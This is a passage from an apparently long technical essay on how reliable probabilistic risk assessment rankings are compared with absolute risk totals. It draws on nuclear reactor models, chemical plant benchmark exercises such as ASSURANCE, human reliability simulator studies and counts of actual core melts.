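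The added common-cause failure is a shared fault that disables both diesels with probability 0.0015, or 5% of the failure probability of one diesel. It doubles the plant's total risk but leaves the sequences in the same order. Within the blackout sequence, however, the shared fault alone now accounts for 52% of total risk, and the Fussell-Vesely importance of one diesel failing by itself drops from 64% to 31%. A plant manager should now worry less about the reliability of each diesel and more about what the two have in common, such as their fuel or the crew that services them. A ranking that omits the shared fault would not show this. In *Issues and Recommendations for Advancement of PRA Technology in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, a consultant's review for the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, Fleming (2003) found that analysts tended to omit common-cause failures when ranking components,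 and that there was confusion about whether to include them.

The last row adds an earthquake strong enough to damage the core no matter what else works, with a frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year. The three known sequences keep their order and their proportions to one another, so the original ranking of those three was correct, but all of them are minor contributors compared with the earthquake.

Omitting the earthquake also affects the importance measures. Including it lowers the Fussell-Vesely importance of failing to recover power from 64% to 8%, and the risk achievement worth from 3.6 to 1.3. Under the first set of cut-offs the Advisory Committee reported in 2000, power recovery and last-resort cooling would both leave the high-significance class, although neither has changed.

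Here the omission made known items look too important, but an omission can also hide an item's importance. In Fleming's example, a fire disables one of two redundant sets of equipment, and the other set then fails for an unrelated reason. An analyst who leaves out fires will underrate the second set. Fleming doubted that anyone could justify leaving out fires at many older plants, where redundant equipment often stands close together. NRC staff told Fleming that about 20% of the incidents the agency classed as accident precursors involved events, sequences or plant conditions that PRAs do not normally model.

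### The chance that two contributors are in the right order

Real errors are usually partly shared, and simple probability theory shows how much this matters. Suppose analysts estimate that contributor A is *r* times as frequent as contributor B. Assume that each true frequency is lognormally distributed around its estimate, so that its logarithm is normally distributed around the logarithm of the estimate, with the same standard deviation σ for both contributors. Assume also that the two errors, measured in logarithms, are jointly normal with correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

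The estimated order is right if ln A − ln B is positive. This difference is itself normally distributed. Its mean is ln *r*, and its variance is σ² + σ² − 2ρσ², which equals 2σ²(1 − ρ). Therefore:

Chance that the order is right = Φ( ln *r* / (σ√(2(1 − ρ))) )

Φ(*x*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below *x*.

Analysts usually express the spread as an error factor, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. The conversion is σ = ln(error factor) / 1.645, so an error factor of 10 corresponds to a σ of about 1.40. With that spread, the formula gives:

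| Estimated ratio *r* | Errors unrelated (ρ = 0) | Errors largely shared (ρ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71% | 89% |
| 10 | 88% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 99% | over 99.9% |

An estimated ratio of three is weak evidence of the order of two sequences if their errors are unrelated, since a coin toss would get the order right half the time. In the three-sequence reactor, the blackout is estimated to be 2.25 times as frequent as the pipe break. If each sequence had an error factor of 10 and the errors were unrelated, there would be a 66% chance that the blackout is really more frequent than the pipe break and about a 62% chance that it is the most frequent of the three. The chance that the whole order is right would be about 45%, compared with 17% for random guessing.

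Correlation between errors makes a ranking more reliable but the total less reliable. For example, ten contributors of similar size might each have an error factor of 10. If their errors are identical, the ranking is perfect and the total also has an error factor of 10. If the errors are unrelated, they partly offset each other in the sum, so the total has an error factor of only about 3, but the ranking of contributors this close in size is hardly better than chance. Trusting the rankings in a PRA but not the totals therefore assumes that most of the error is shared.

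The assumption of equal spread is reasonable for two pumps but not for a pump and an earthquake. When the two spreads differ, the denominator for unrelated errors becomes √(σ₁² + σ₂²). Two pumps with error factors of 3 and an estimated ratio of 10 have a 99% probability of being in the right order. Replacing the second pump with an earthquake that has an error factor of 30 lowers the probability to 86%. This supports the condition in the NRC's 1979 instructions that compared cases should be similar.

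The formula also assumes that the estimates are unbiased, which is doubtful for the top-ranked contributor because it may rank first as a result of being overestimated. The formula applies only to contributors included in the model.

### Simulations of importance rankings

Researchers have run the same kind of test on full-sized models. They draw a random value for every input from its probability distribution, recompute the importance measures, and repeat this thousands of times. They can then count, for each pair of items, how often one ranks above the other.

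In *Epistemic Uncertainty in the Ranking and Categorization of Probabilistic Safety Assessment Model Elements*, Borgonovo (2008) did this for a large loss-of-coolant accident at the Advanced Test Reactor, a research reactor in Idaho. The model had 44 basic events (individual failures) and 289 minimal cut sets. Every basic event had an error factor of 10, the errors were unrelated, and the simulation had 4,096 runs.

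The two importance measures behaved very differently. When ranked by risk achievement worth, the failures tied for first stayed first in every run, and those at the bottom stayed there. Only the middle of the list was uncertain. For example, one group of failures had a 30% chance of overtaking a group ranked above it.

No position in the Fussell-Vesely importance ranking was certain. The failure ranked first had a 28% to 46% chance of falling below each of six others, the lowest of them ranked tenth. The failure ranked second had a 25% chance of falling below the one ranked fourteenth. The ranking became particularly unreliable from about seventh place down, and in one pair the higher-ranked failure was ahead in only 49% of the runs.

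The definitions of the measures explain much of this difference. A component's own failure probability does not enter the numerator of its risk achievement worth, and the denominator is the same for every component. An analyst can therefore rank backup feedwater by this measure without knowing how reliable it is, as long as the estimates for the rest of the plant are reasonable. Fussell-Vesely importance, by contrast, rises in proportion to the component's own failure probability, which is often the most uncertain number. Ranking components by risk achievement worth to decide what to inspect may therefore be less sensitive to error than ranking them by Fussell-Vesely importance to decide what to improve.

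Borgonovo also tested the categories that regulators and plant owners use, with cut-offs of 10 for risk achievement worth and 0.05 for Fussell-Vesely importance. Eight of the 44 failures most often fell into a less important category than the one given by the single best estimates. One of them had a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.062 on the best estimates but fell below the 0.05 cut-off in 73% of the runs. Another was split 51% to 49% between two categories.

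Risk achievement worth looked less dependable in a NASA model of a crewed lunar mission. Borgonovo and Smith (2012), in *Composite Multilinearity, Epistemic Uncertainty and Risk Achievement Worth*, plotted the measure's range for each failure and found so much overlap that, in their view, a decision-maker could not separate important from unimportant elements with certainty. But overlapping ranges are weaker evidence of an unstable order than they appear. Every failure's value is divided by the same total, so an unusually low total raises all the values together, and two ranges can overlap even if one failure ranks above the other in every run. Counting how often each pair changes places, as Borgonovo did for the research reactor, tests the order more directly.

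Borgonovo and Smith also proposed a version of the measure that accounts for what a failure reveals. In the earlier example of diesels that fail either 1% or 5% of the time, a failure of diesel A suggests that the make is bad, so the expected failure probability of diesel B rises from 3% to 4.3%. In the three-sequence reactor, this correction raises the total by 29% but the risk achievement worth of a diesel by only 12%, from about 22 to 24. The uncorrected ratio is less wrong than the uncorrected total because the correction raises both the numerator and the denominator.

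Shortcuts in the calculation can also introduce errors. Standard PRA software adds up cut sets as though they never overlapped, which overstates the risk, and discards those below some threshold, which understates it. Epstein and Rauzy, in *Can We Trust PSA?*, solved all 181 sequences of a large nuclear model exactly and compared the results with those of the standard method. The standard method got a significant proportion of the sequence frequencies wrong and, to a lesser extent, some component rankings. This is one of the few direct comparisons of absolute and relative results with a known right answer, and it favours the practitioners' view. However, it is a single test case, the answer is known to be right only for the model, and Epstein and Rauzy warned against drawing definitive conclusions from it.

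The discarded cut sets can greatly affect the total. Epstein and Rauzy give the example of software that keeps a thousand cut sets of 10⁻⁹ each and drops a million of 10⁻¹¹, which makes the total about ten times too low. Fleming found that truncation could also affect rankings. Some components had a computed risk achievement worth below 2, a common threshold, when the true value was above it.

These simulations have limitations that bias the results in opposite directions. Borgonovo assumed that the errors were unrelated, which makes a ranking look less stable than it would be with shared errors. But the simulation varied only the inputs, without changing the model's structure or adding missing sequences, which makes the ranking look more stable than it is.

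### How caution distorts a ranking

Safety analysts who are unsure of a number often choose a pessimistic one. This is fairly harmless when estimating total risk, because the result can serve as an upper limit, but it can make comparisons misleading even when the analyst is equally pessimistic about everything.

El-Shanawany shows this with a system of two independent protective barriers, one of which is sometimes out of service for maintenance. The best estimate is that each barrier fails once in a thousand demands, and the cautious estimate is once in a hundred.

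| | Best estimate | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Both barriers in service: chance that both fail | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ |
| One barrier out for maintenance: chance that the other fails | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² |
| Increase in risk during maintenance | 1,000 times | 100 times |
| Share of yearly risk from 12 hours of maintenance | 58% | 12% |
| Share of yearly risk from 4 days of maintenance | 92% | 53% |

The cautious analyst overstates the risk during maintenance tenfold but the risk in normal operation a hundredfold, because the exaggeration enters once for each barrier. This makes maintenance look comparatively safe. An owner relying on the cautious figures would think that twelve hours of maintenance accounted for about an eighth of the yearly risk, when the best estimate is more than half. El-Shanawany calls this a hidden optimism. The shares of risk shift here for the same reason as they did when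 all the failure probabilities of the three-sequence reactor doubled.

Multiplying cautious values also exaggerates the caution. In another of El-Shanawany's examples, an analyst takes the 95th percentile for each of two failure probabilities and multiplies them to get 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. The true 95th percentile of the product is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, just over a quarter of that, because both probabilities are unlikely to be so high at once. The exaggeration grows with the number of failures in a sequence, so the analyst is most cautious about the accidents with the most barriers against them.

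Analysts tend to be most cautious about what they understand least, so the exaggeration is also uneven. The tenfold change to the operator figure in the three-sequence reactor could easily come from an analyst who had a reasonable estimate of 0.004 and entered 0.04 to be safe. The pipe break would then appear to be 80% of the risk, and the plant might spend its money on operator training instead of the diesels, which are the larger problem.

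Plant owners who had no full study of fires or earthquakes sometimes proposed to use deliberately pessimistic assumptions instead. Fleming thought this looked reasonable but worked against the purpose of the ranking, which was to direct resources to the most important equipment. Fleming also suspected that the review process was biased. Owners had an incentive to re-examine the largest contributors and reduce them through more careful analysis, but nobody made a similar effort to check whether the small contributors had been underestimated. Reviewers typically read about the top 100 cut sets, which in some models made up only a few percent of the total, so they were unlikely to find a mistake that had pushed a contributor down the list.

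### Ratios, costs and when to stop

The ratio of two uncertain numbers is more uncertain than either number when their errors are mostly unrelated, but less uncertain when their errors are strongly correlated. Under the assumptions used for the ordering formula, the logarithm of the ratio has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − ρ)). If each number has an error factor of 10, the ratio has an error factor of 26 at ρ = 0, 10 at ρ = 0.5 and 4.3 at ρ = 0.8.

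A ranking, however, can be correct even if the ratio is inaccurate, because it depends only on which of the two numbers is larger. If one contributor appears to be 100 times as large as the other, the order is 99% certain even when the ratio has an error factor of 26. The objection is therefore much stronger against a claim such as "fires are three times as important as floods" than against the claim that fires matter more.

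Whether errors cancel depends mainly on ρ, which none of these studies measured. It should be high when the analyst compares two similar pumps, or two versions of the same plant, because the two estimates share most of the model. It should be low when the analyst compares a pump with an earthquake, because the two estimates rely on largely different data and methods.

Rankings may also be useful without being accurate. In *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) concluded that the totals from quantitative risk assessment are not accurate enough for the decisions based on them, mainly because separate teams disagree so widely. They found it plausible that doing the assessment leads to safer systems anyway, for example by helping engineers set priorities. Practitioners believed in this benefit, but it had never been tested against a control, such as a similar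 project that used no numbers, so the paper does not establish that the rankings are valuable.

Some decisions require the absolute scale. Consider again the three-sequence reactor, and suppose that halving the chance that power stays off and halving the operator's error rate would each cost $1 million. Over forty years, the first improvement would avert 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ core-damaging accidents and the second 8 × 10⁻⁵. If such an accident would cost $10 billion, the benefits are as follows.

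| True frequencies | Benefit of better power recovery | Benefit of fewer operator errors | Upgrades worth $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the estimates | $180,000 | $80,000 | Neither |
| Equal to the estimates | $1.8 million | $800,000 | Power recovery |
| Ten times the estimates | $18 million | $8 million | Both |

Power recovery is the better purchase in every row. That ranking is all an owner needs if they have already decided to spend $1 million, but they need the total to decide how much to spend or when the plant is safe enough to stop spending. Rae and colleagues list trading risk against other concerns among the uses that might not require an accurate total, but this seems right only when the budget is fixed in advance. They do call assessing the absolute size of a risk "a necessary part of a well-regulated safety process".

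The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards took a similar position in its 2000 letter. The committee thought it best to decide by calculating how much each option would change core damage frequency, and to use importance measures only where this is difficult, such as when deciding which equipment needs special quality requirements. Even then, it wanted an expert panel to make the final classification after seeing how the classification changed under other methods and assumptions.

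An absolute figure must be more accurate the closer it is to the limit. Rae and colleagues give the example of an aircraft system that must not fail dangerously more than once in a million flight hours. If the estimate is 0.8 failures per million hours, an error of 0.2 is enough to hide a violation. An estimate a thousand times below the limit could be wrong by a factor of several hundred without changing the decision.

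Fleming describes a real case of this kind. Owners of boiling-water reactors wanted to inspect certain repaired pipe welds less often, and analysts calculated how much this would raise core damage frequency. Uncertainties elsewhere in the PRA cancelled, because only the sequences that involved the welds changed. The uncertainty in the increase still spanned several powers of ten, because how often such welds fail and how much inspection helps were poorly known, but the analysts were more than 99.9% confident that the increase was below the NRC's guideline. Ranking two such changes by risk would have been harder, unless their estimates were very far apart or their errors were largely shared.

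## Separate teams assessing the same system

Nobody can tell from a single PRA how strongly an analyst's errors on different items are correlated. The nearest thing to a controlled experiment is a benchmark exercise, in which organisers compare the results of several teams assessing the same system, so any differences come from the analysts, their methods or their data.

Benchmark exercises can reveal errors, but they cannot show that an estimate is accurate. If two teams' estimates differ by a factor of 100, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of 10 or more. Likewise, if one team ranks a pump above a valve and another does the reverse, one of them is mistaken. If the teams agree, they may both be right or share a mistake.

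### The early European exercises

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran four exercises covering system reliability, common-cause failure, human reliability and whole event sequences. Poucet (1991) summarised them in *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development*.

In the system reliability exercise, each team's stated error range was significantly narrower than the spread of best estimates across the teams. Aniello Amendola published this finding in 1986, and *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002), which he co-wrote, presents it as the exercise's main lesson. Someone who had read only one team's study would therefore have been too confident in it. The Lewis group had also concluded that the Reactor Safety Study's error bands were too narrow, but it did so by reading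 the study rather than by comparing results from separate teams.

In the common-cause exercise, ten teams analysed the auxiliary feedwater system of the Grohnde reactor in Germany. According to *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987), they had to identify, model and quantify the dependent failures, so they could diverge at any of these stages. For the event-sequence exercise, a project record on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, describes a plan to analyse one sequence with the techniques used in the common-cause and human reliability exercises.

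Fifteen teams from eleven countries took part in the human reliability exercise (Poucet, 1988, *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*). Human reliability analysis is the part of a PRA that estimates how often people make mistakes. *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) describes the exercise in detail. The teams studied two tasks performed by the operators of a German pressurised-water reactor. The first was routine testing and maintenance. In the second, the plant lost outside power, and the operators had 40 minutes to act before the water in the steam generators fell to a critical level.

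The organisers ran the maintenance task in three rounds, leaving the teams less freedom each time:

- In the first round, each team worked in its own way. Comparison was virtually impossible, because the teams had divided the job into different steps or concentrated on different parts of it.
- In the second round, the organisers chose two errors for everyone to analyse and told the teams which two methods to use. The estimates still varied widely.
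- In the third round, the organisers supplied the whole analysis of one error, a failure to notice that a valve had not closed, and the teams only had to estimate its probability. The spread shrank, but considerable differences remained.

THERP, one of the two methods, uses printed tables of error probabilities. Some teams used different tables, and others picked different lines from the same table. Poucet found that many estimates differed by several orders of magnitude even after differences in modelling were removed.

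The exercise also cast doubt on the idea that more detailed analysis gives a better list of contributors. The teams that divided the work most finely tended to overlook the most important errors. Boring and colleagues point out that the organisers compared single figures without uncertainty bounds, which might have covered some of the disagreements. But bounds as narrow as those in the system reliability exercise would not have covered all of them.

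### ASSURANCE: six sets of frequencies for one ammonia store

In the ASSURANCE project, which ran from May 1998 to April 2001, seven teams from consultancies, research institutes, a university and Britain's safety regulator assessed an ammonia store that supplied a fertiliser plant. The site had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes, ten pressurised tanks of 100 tonnes each, a pipeline, a ship terminal and a truck station. All teams received the same documents and could join a single site visit. Lauridsen and colleagues published each team's frequencies, which allows a direct test of rankings.

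Each team identified hazards and calculated the risk in its own way. All seven also assessed a common set of eleven accidents so that the organisers could compare their results. Six teams estimated how often the accidents would happen. The seventh, team 6, counted the independent barriers that would have to fail before each accident could happen. The table ranks the eight accidents for which all six probabilistic teams gave a frequency, with 1 as the most frequent.

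| Accident | Highest ÷ lowest frequency | Team 1 | Team 2 | Team 3 | Team 4 | Team 5 | Team 7 | Barriers (team 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship loading arm fails | 1,400 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 4-inch pipe to users breaks | 12 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 8-inch feed pipe leaks | 42 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Truck loading arm fails | 25,000 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
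| 4-inch pipe from pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 20-inch pipe from refrigerated tank breaks | 100 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Pressurised tank ruptures | 26 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Truck tank ruptures | 150 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1–2 |

The teams disagreed most about the arm that connects a truck to the store. Team 3 expected it to fail about once in 270 years and team 2 about once in 6.7 million years, so at least one of them was wrong by a factor of more than 150.

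Lauridsen and colleagues nevertheless found "good consensus on the ranking", with full agreement that a truck tank rupture was the least likely accident. The agreement holds for the eight accidents in the table, but among all eleven, team 4 gave a lower frequency for the break of a 10-inch pipe, and team 3 for one version of a refrigerated tank failure. Four of the six teams ranked the ship loading arm accident as the most likely.

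Lauridsen and colleagues did not publish rank correlations, so those given here were calculated from their table. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Across the fifteen pairs of probabilistic teams, the average is 0.62, with a range from 0.24 to 0.98.

Much of this agreement comes from the truck tank, which was easy to rank. Most teams assumed that a truck would be on site for no more than 60 hours a year, and the teams' geometric mean frequency for a tank rupture was about 80 times lower than for the next rarest accident. The teams agreed only moderately on the order of the other seven accidents. Without the truck tank, the average correlation falls to 0.42, and two pairs of teams have slightly negative correlations.

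The same data give a rough estimate of ρ, the correlation between one analyst's errors on different items. Team 3 gave the highest frequency for nine of the eleven accidents, but such general pessimism does not change a team's ranking of the accidents. In an analysis of variance on the logarithms of the frequencies, about 35% of the disagreement comes from some teams being consistently higher or lower than others, and the other 65% comes from disagreements about particular accidents.

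This puts ρ at about 0.35, and a single team's estimate has an error factor of nearly 50. If the teams' average were the truth, the ordering formula given earlier implies that a team whose estimates for two accidents differed tenfold would have an 80% chance of ordering them correctly, rising to 96% if the estimates differed a hundredfold. These figures rest on only 48 numbers and cannot reflect errors that all six teams shared. They suggest that errors partly canceled at this plant, but that most of the disagreement was the kind that can change a ranking.

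Team 6 ranked the truck tank among the most likely accidents and the ship loading arm among the least likely, almost the opposite of the other teams. Its ranking had an average rank correlation of −0.34 with theirs. Lauridsen and colleagues attribute the difference to the method, because the number of barriers means little without a judgement of how good each one is. One weak barrier may fail more often than three strong ones together, so even a ranking without probabilities depends on some estimate of how often things fail.

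### Why the ASSURANCE teams disagreed

Many of the differences came from ordinary assumptions about the plant. For the 10-inch pipe, the highest estimate was 20,000 times the lowest. One team assumed the pipe was in use 20 hours a year, while two others assumed it was always in use. The teams also considered different lengths of pipe, from 10 metres to 900. Lauridsen and colleagues attribute some of the differences to the exercise itself, because the teams had limited contact with plant staff and some accidents were ambiguously defined. In normal work, an analyst could ask the staff how often the pipe was in use.

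The organisers therefore gave everyone the same pipe lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries, and asked for new estimates. The ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest fell from 20,000 to 6 for the 10-inch pipe, and from 6,800 to 44 for the 4-inch pipe from the pressurised tank. All six teams now ranked the ship loading arm first.

However, the teams did not agree better on the order as a whole. The average rank correlation for the same eight accidents, again a new calculation, fell from 0.62 to 0.51. Most of the fall was due to team 5, whose estimate for the truck tank had risen more than six hundredfold. Without that team, the average went from 0.72 to 0.70. One likely reason agreement did not improve is that the common assumptions made every pipe 10 metres long, so the pipes' estimated frequencies were closer together and their order was harder to determine.

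Estimates for the truck loading arm still differed by a factor of 14,000. Team 3 had split the failure into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves while connected, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. Published failure data existed only for a broken arm. The team had to guess the frequencies of the other three causes, and these guesses made up most of its estimate. Without team 3, the highest estimate would have been only 40 times the lowest.

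Lauridsen and colleagues call team 3's figure exceptionally pessimistic, but the exercise cannot show that it was wrong. A truck driving off while still connected is a plausible accident, and a team that uses only published data on broken arms may leave it out. The other five teams may have agreed more closely because they used similar data. Excluding team 3's figure would improve the agreement, but it could remove the most complete analysis.

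The teams also disagreed about the consequences. Some took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that its whole contents escaped at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one assumed that 40% of the roof would break. For a ruptured ship's tank that spilled ammonia onto water, estimates of the distance at which the gas could kill 1% of people ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres under the same weather conditions. Combining such estimates with the frequencies introduces further errors that a ranking by frequency alone does not reflect.

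These differences could affect where people are allowed to build. On one common measure, the planning zone around a plant is the area where a person always present would have more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of being killed by an accident at the plant. Five teams calculated zones of this kind, with average radii from 820 to 1,676 metres. At a threshold of one in 100,000 per year, the range was much wider, from 125 to 1,310 metres.

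Despite the wide spread, every team that calculated how many people an accident with a frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year would affect found the plant unacceptable. Their estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000 people, and the Dutch limit for a new plant would have allowed 10. This absolute judgement was easier than it would be for a typical plant because the organisers had deliberately invented a dense population near the site.

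The ASSURANCE results concern chemical plants and may not carry over to reactors, because reactor analysts have their own data and methods and their PRAs usually go into much more detail. But the results show that "good consensus on the ranking" can mean that teams agree mainly about the extremes.

### Shared rules and shared mistakes

A Dutch exercise soon afterwards produced much closer agreement. *Benchmark risk analysis models* (Ale, Golbach and colleagues, 2002) compared five sets of methods and software on an imaginary plant that handled toxic and flammable substances. The organisers asked every participant to follow the "coloured books", the Dutch guidelines for such calculations. All of them departed from the guidelines somewhere, because of their software, for practical reasons or on principle, but their results were still mostly within a factor of ten of each other.

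Ale and colleagues considered this a tremendous improvement on earlier exercises. They found few differences where the books listed an accident and gave its frequency, and larger differences where the method was less established. They thought further improvement would be difficult unless the law made the guidelines compulsory.

One would expect this pattern if the agreement came from the guidelines. If a book gives a failure frequency that is ten times too low, everyone who follows it will make the same error, and comparing their results will not reveal it. Boring and colleagues similarly criticise the chemical exercises they reviewed, including ASSURANCE and an earlier study in which eleven teams assessed an ammonia plant, for comparing the teams' results with one another but never with real data. Agreement reached by following common rules is therefore weak evidence that the totals are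 accurate. Common rules can still make comparisons fairer, since an error in shared pipe data should largely cancel when a regulator compares two plants with similar pipes.

In *Benchmark Exercise on Risk Assessment Methods*, Ham, Marangon and colleagues describe how nine organisations from seven countries each assessed a virtual hydrogen filling station in their own way. Two of them carried out full quantitative assessments. Their results differed considerably, although both found a relatively high risk to the public. Ham and colleagues think both found a high risk partly because their models could not account for hydrogen's tendency to rise, so the agreement may be partly due to a shared error.

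Two other participants used a risk matrix, a grid that sorts accidents into colour bands by likelihood and severity. The University of Pisa placed more than 20 accidents in the red band, even after allowing for alarms and automatic shutdown. GexCon, a Norwegian company, put every accident in the green band, meaning no further precautions were needed. The two had divided the axes of the grid very differently. An accident's colour band depends on absolute thresholds, though it may look like a relative result. The two organisations could therefore have ranked the accidents in exactly the same order and still disagreed about whether further precautions were needed.

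### Human reliability methods tested against people

Unlike comparisons between teams, comparisons with observed behaviour can show whether a prediction was right. Researchers have made several such comparisons for human reliability analysis, because people can make mistakes in a simulator often enough for the rate to be measured. Boring and colleagues describe two early examples, by Zimolong and by Kirwan.

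Zimolong had 48 people run a simulated manufacturing process under twelve conditions that differed in workload, information and pay. Judges ranked the conditions by how difficult they expected the task to be, but their ranking had a rank correlation of only 0.38 with the actual error rates. The overall error probability was 0.029, and the estimates of it were much better than the ranking. One method gave 0.037, and THERP gave 0.016 or 0.024, depending on how the analyst adjusted it.

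In Zimolong's experiment, the absolute figure was nearly right but the ranking was poor, which is the opposite of what the practitioners' view predicts. The experiment is weak evidence about how trained analysts perform, however, because the judges were not experts in the methods and some of the errors Zimolong counted were deliberate gambles by participants who had a reason to delay maintenance.

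Kirwan had 30 trained analysts, ten for each of three methods, estimate the probabilities of 30 errors, nearly all of which had known rates from plants or simulators. On average, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value. About 77% of the analysts made estimates that correlated significantly with the true values, so most could tell likely errors from unlikely ones to some extent. But they were poor judges of their own accuracy, and were overconfident about as often as underconfident. The errors mostly concerned maintenance, and the test did not cover diagnosing an unfamiliar emergency, which is often the harder problem in a reactor accident.

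Two later studies did cover emergencies. Organisations from ten countries took part in the first, described in the NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study*. Analysts predicted how reactor crews would respond to accidents in the Halden research simulator in Norway, and the researchers compared the predictions with what the crews did. Only one method was used by more than one team, so it was hard to separate the effect of a method from that of the people applying it.

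The second study, in the United States, was designed to solve this problem. *Overview and Preliminary Results of the U.S. Empirical HRA Study*, by Bye, Dang and colleagues, describes how nine teams made predictions for crews at a plant's training simulator, with two teams using each of the main methods. The analysts visited the plant and interviewed instructors, as they would for a real PRA. The researchers then ranked four tasks by difficulty, based on the number of failures, the problems they observed and the opinions of the crews' supervisors.

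| Task | Crews that failed | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the coolant pumps and start a backup pump before the seals overheat | 4 of 4 | Very difficult |
| Isolate a ruptured steam generator within 40 minutes, during another emergency | 3 of 4 | Difficult |
| Start emergency cooling after a total loss of feedwater | 0 of 4 | Fairly difficult to difficult |
| Isolate a ruptured steam generator with no other complication | 0 of 3 | Easy |

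Most methods ranked the tasks correctly, and the few errors involved the two hardest. This is a success for relative results because the analysts made their predictions without knowing how the crews had performed. The second and fourth tasks are particularly informative because they require much the same action. An analyst who considered only the action would have rated them equally difficult, but in the complicated scenario other procedures took priority and delayed the crews.

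The test was much better at checking the order of the predictions than their size. When all four crews fail, the true failure probability could, at 95% confidence, be anything above 47%, so the researchers could detect a prediction that was far too optimistic about the hardest task. When none of three crews fails, the true probability could be anything below 63%, so predictions of 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 for the easiest task would both have been consistent with the results.

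A PRA often requires these low probabilities because the analyst has to compare human errors with equipment failures, as in the three-sequence reactor. The simulator studies support rankings of human errors against one another, but not the broader claim that PRA rankings are reliable in general.

### Disagreements in practice

Outside the exercises, disagreements are harder to interpret because the systems may also differ. The Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (2017), a group of national nuclear regulators, compared PRAs for reactors of one design, the EPR. Even these reactors differed in their control systems, ventilation and fuel-pool cooling. If the PRAs for two such reactors give very different totals, one plant may be safer, or the analysts may have made different assumptions. To separate these explanations, someone would have to run both plants through the same model or have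 both teams assess the same plant.

Disagreements are also harder to settle when the parties want different answers. Pasman and Rogers observe in *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?* that major industrial projects always have supporters and opponents, and that independent analysts can reach results orders of magnitude apart. They consider it essential to report ranges of uncertainty, but add that analysts still rarely do so. Without a range, each side can present its own figure as the answer.

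A regulator and a plant owner can also disagree about how much a single fault raised the risk. Suppose diesel generator A in the three-sequence reactor turns out to have been broken for 30 days. The regulator uses the original model, in which the chance of not recovering outside power in time is 0.2. The owner uses 0.05, arguing that the local grid is unusually reliable.

| | Regulator | Owner |
|---|---|---|
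| Total with the diesel working normally, per year | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total with the diesel broken, per year | 3.05 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Factor by which the risk rose | 22 | 11 |
| Added chance of core damage over 30 days | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The two sides disagree by a factor of two about the relative increase and four about the absolute increase. Both would conclude that the diesel matters a great deal and needs fixing. But if the penalty depended on whether the fault had added more than 10⁻⁵ to the chance of core damage, the outcome would depend on whose estimate of grid recovery the regulator accepted.

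## Reactor predictions compared with accidents

Teams that agree on a core damage frequency may share a mistake that only a comparison with real accidents can reveal. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *International Status and Prospects for Nuclear Power 2025* (2025) reports about 20,200 reactor-years of operation worldwide by the end of 2024. Recent PRAs of American plants average about 5 × 10⁻⁵ core-damaging accidents per reactor-year. At that rate, about one core would have melted worldwide, but the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed five.

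Comparing actual melts with predicted core damage slightly favours the PRAs, because core damage comes before melting and does not always lead to it. The difference is usually small. Siu and colleagues report that the fuel at Three Mile Island began to melt about 40 minutes after the first damage, and some PRAs treat the two conditions as one.

### Counting core melts

There is no official public list of core melts. Governments must report significant nuclear events to the IAEA, but the agency keeps the reports public for only twelve months (Rose and Sweeting, 2016, *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*). Researchers therefore compile their own lists, which differ.

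Rose and Sweeting count four accidents in power reactors: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima, and one near Dumfries, Scotland, in 1967. Raju (2014) counts six in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, adding two at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980) and one at Greifswald in East Germany (1989), but omitting the Scottish one. The first Saint-Laurent accident melted only 50 kilograms of fuel.

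Rose and Sweeting also disagree with Raju about how to count the three reactor meltdowns at Fukushima. They count one accident because a single earthquake and tsunami caused all three, while Raju counts three because each reactor also contributes its own operating years to the total. Raju's count is right for estimating how many reactors will melt down, and Rose and Sweeting's is right for estimating how often an accident will happen.

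The table uses these choices and covers the record up to the end of 2024. If the true rate is λ and reactors have run for *T* reactor-years, the chance of exactly *n* independent accidents is e^(−λ*T*)(λ*T*)ⁿ / *n*!. The 95% interval contains the rates at which the observed count would not be surprisingly high or low. The last column gives the chance of at least the observed number of melts if the true rate were 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or 0.5 per 10,000 reactor-years.

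| What is counted | Melts | Reactor-years | Melts per 10,000 reactor-years | 95% interval | Chance if the true rate is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, three famous accidents | 3 | 20,200 | 1.5 | 0.3–4.3 | 8% |
| World, Rose and Sweeting's accidents | 4 | 20,200 | 2.0 | 0.5–5.1 | 2% |
| World, Raju's accidents | 6 | 20,200 | 3.0 | 1.1–6.5 | 0.06% |
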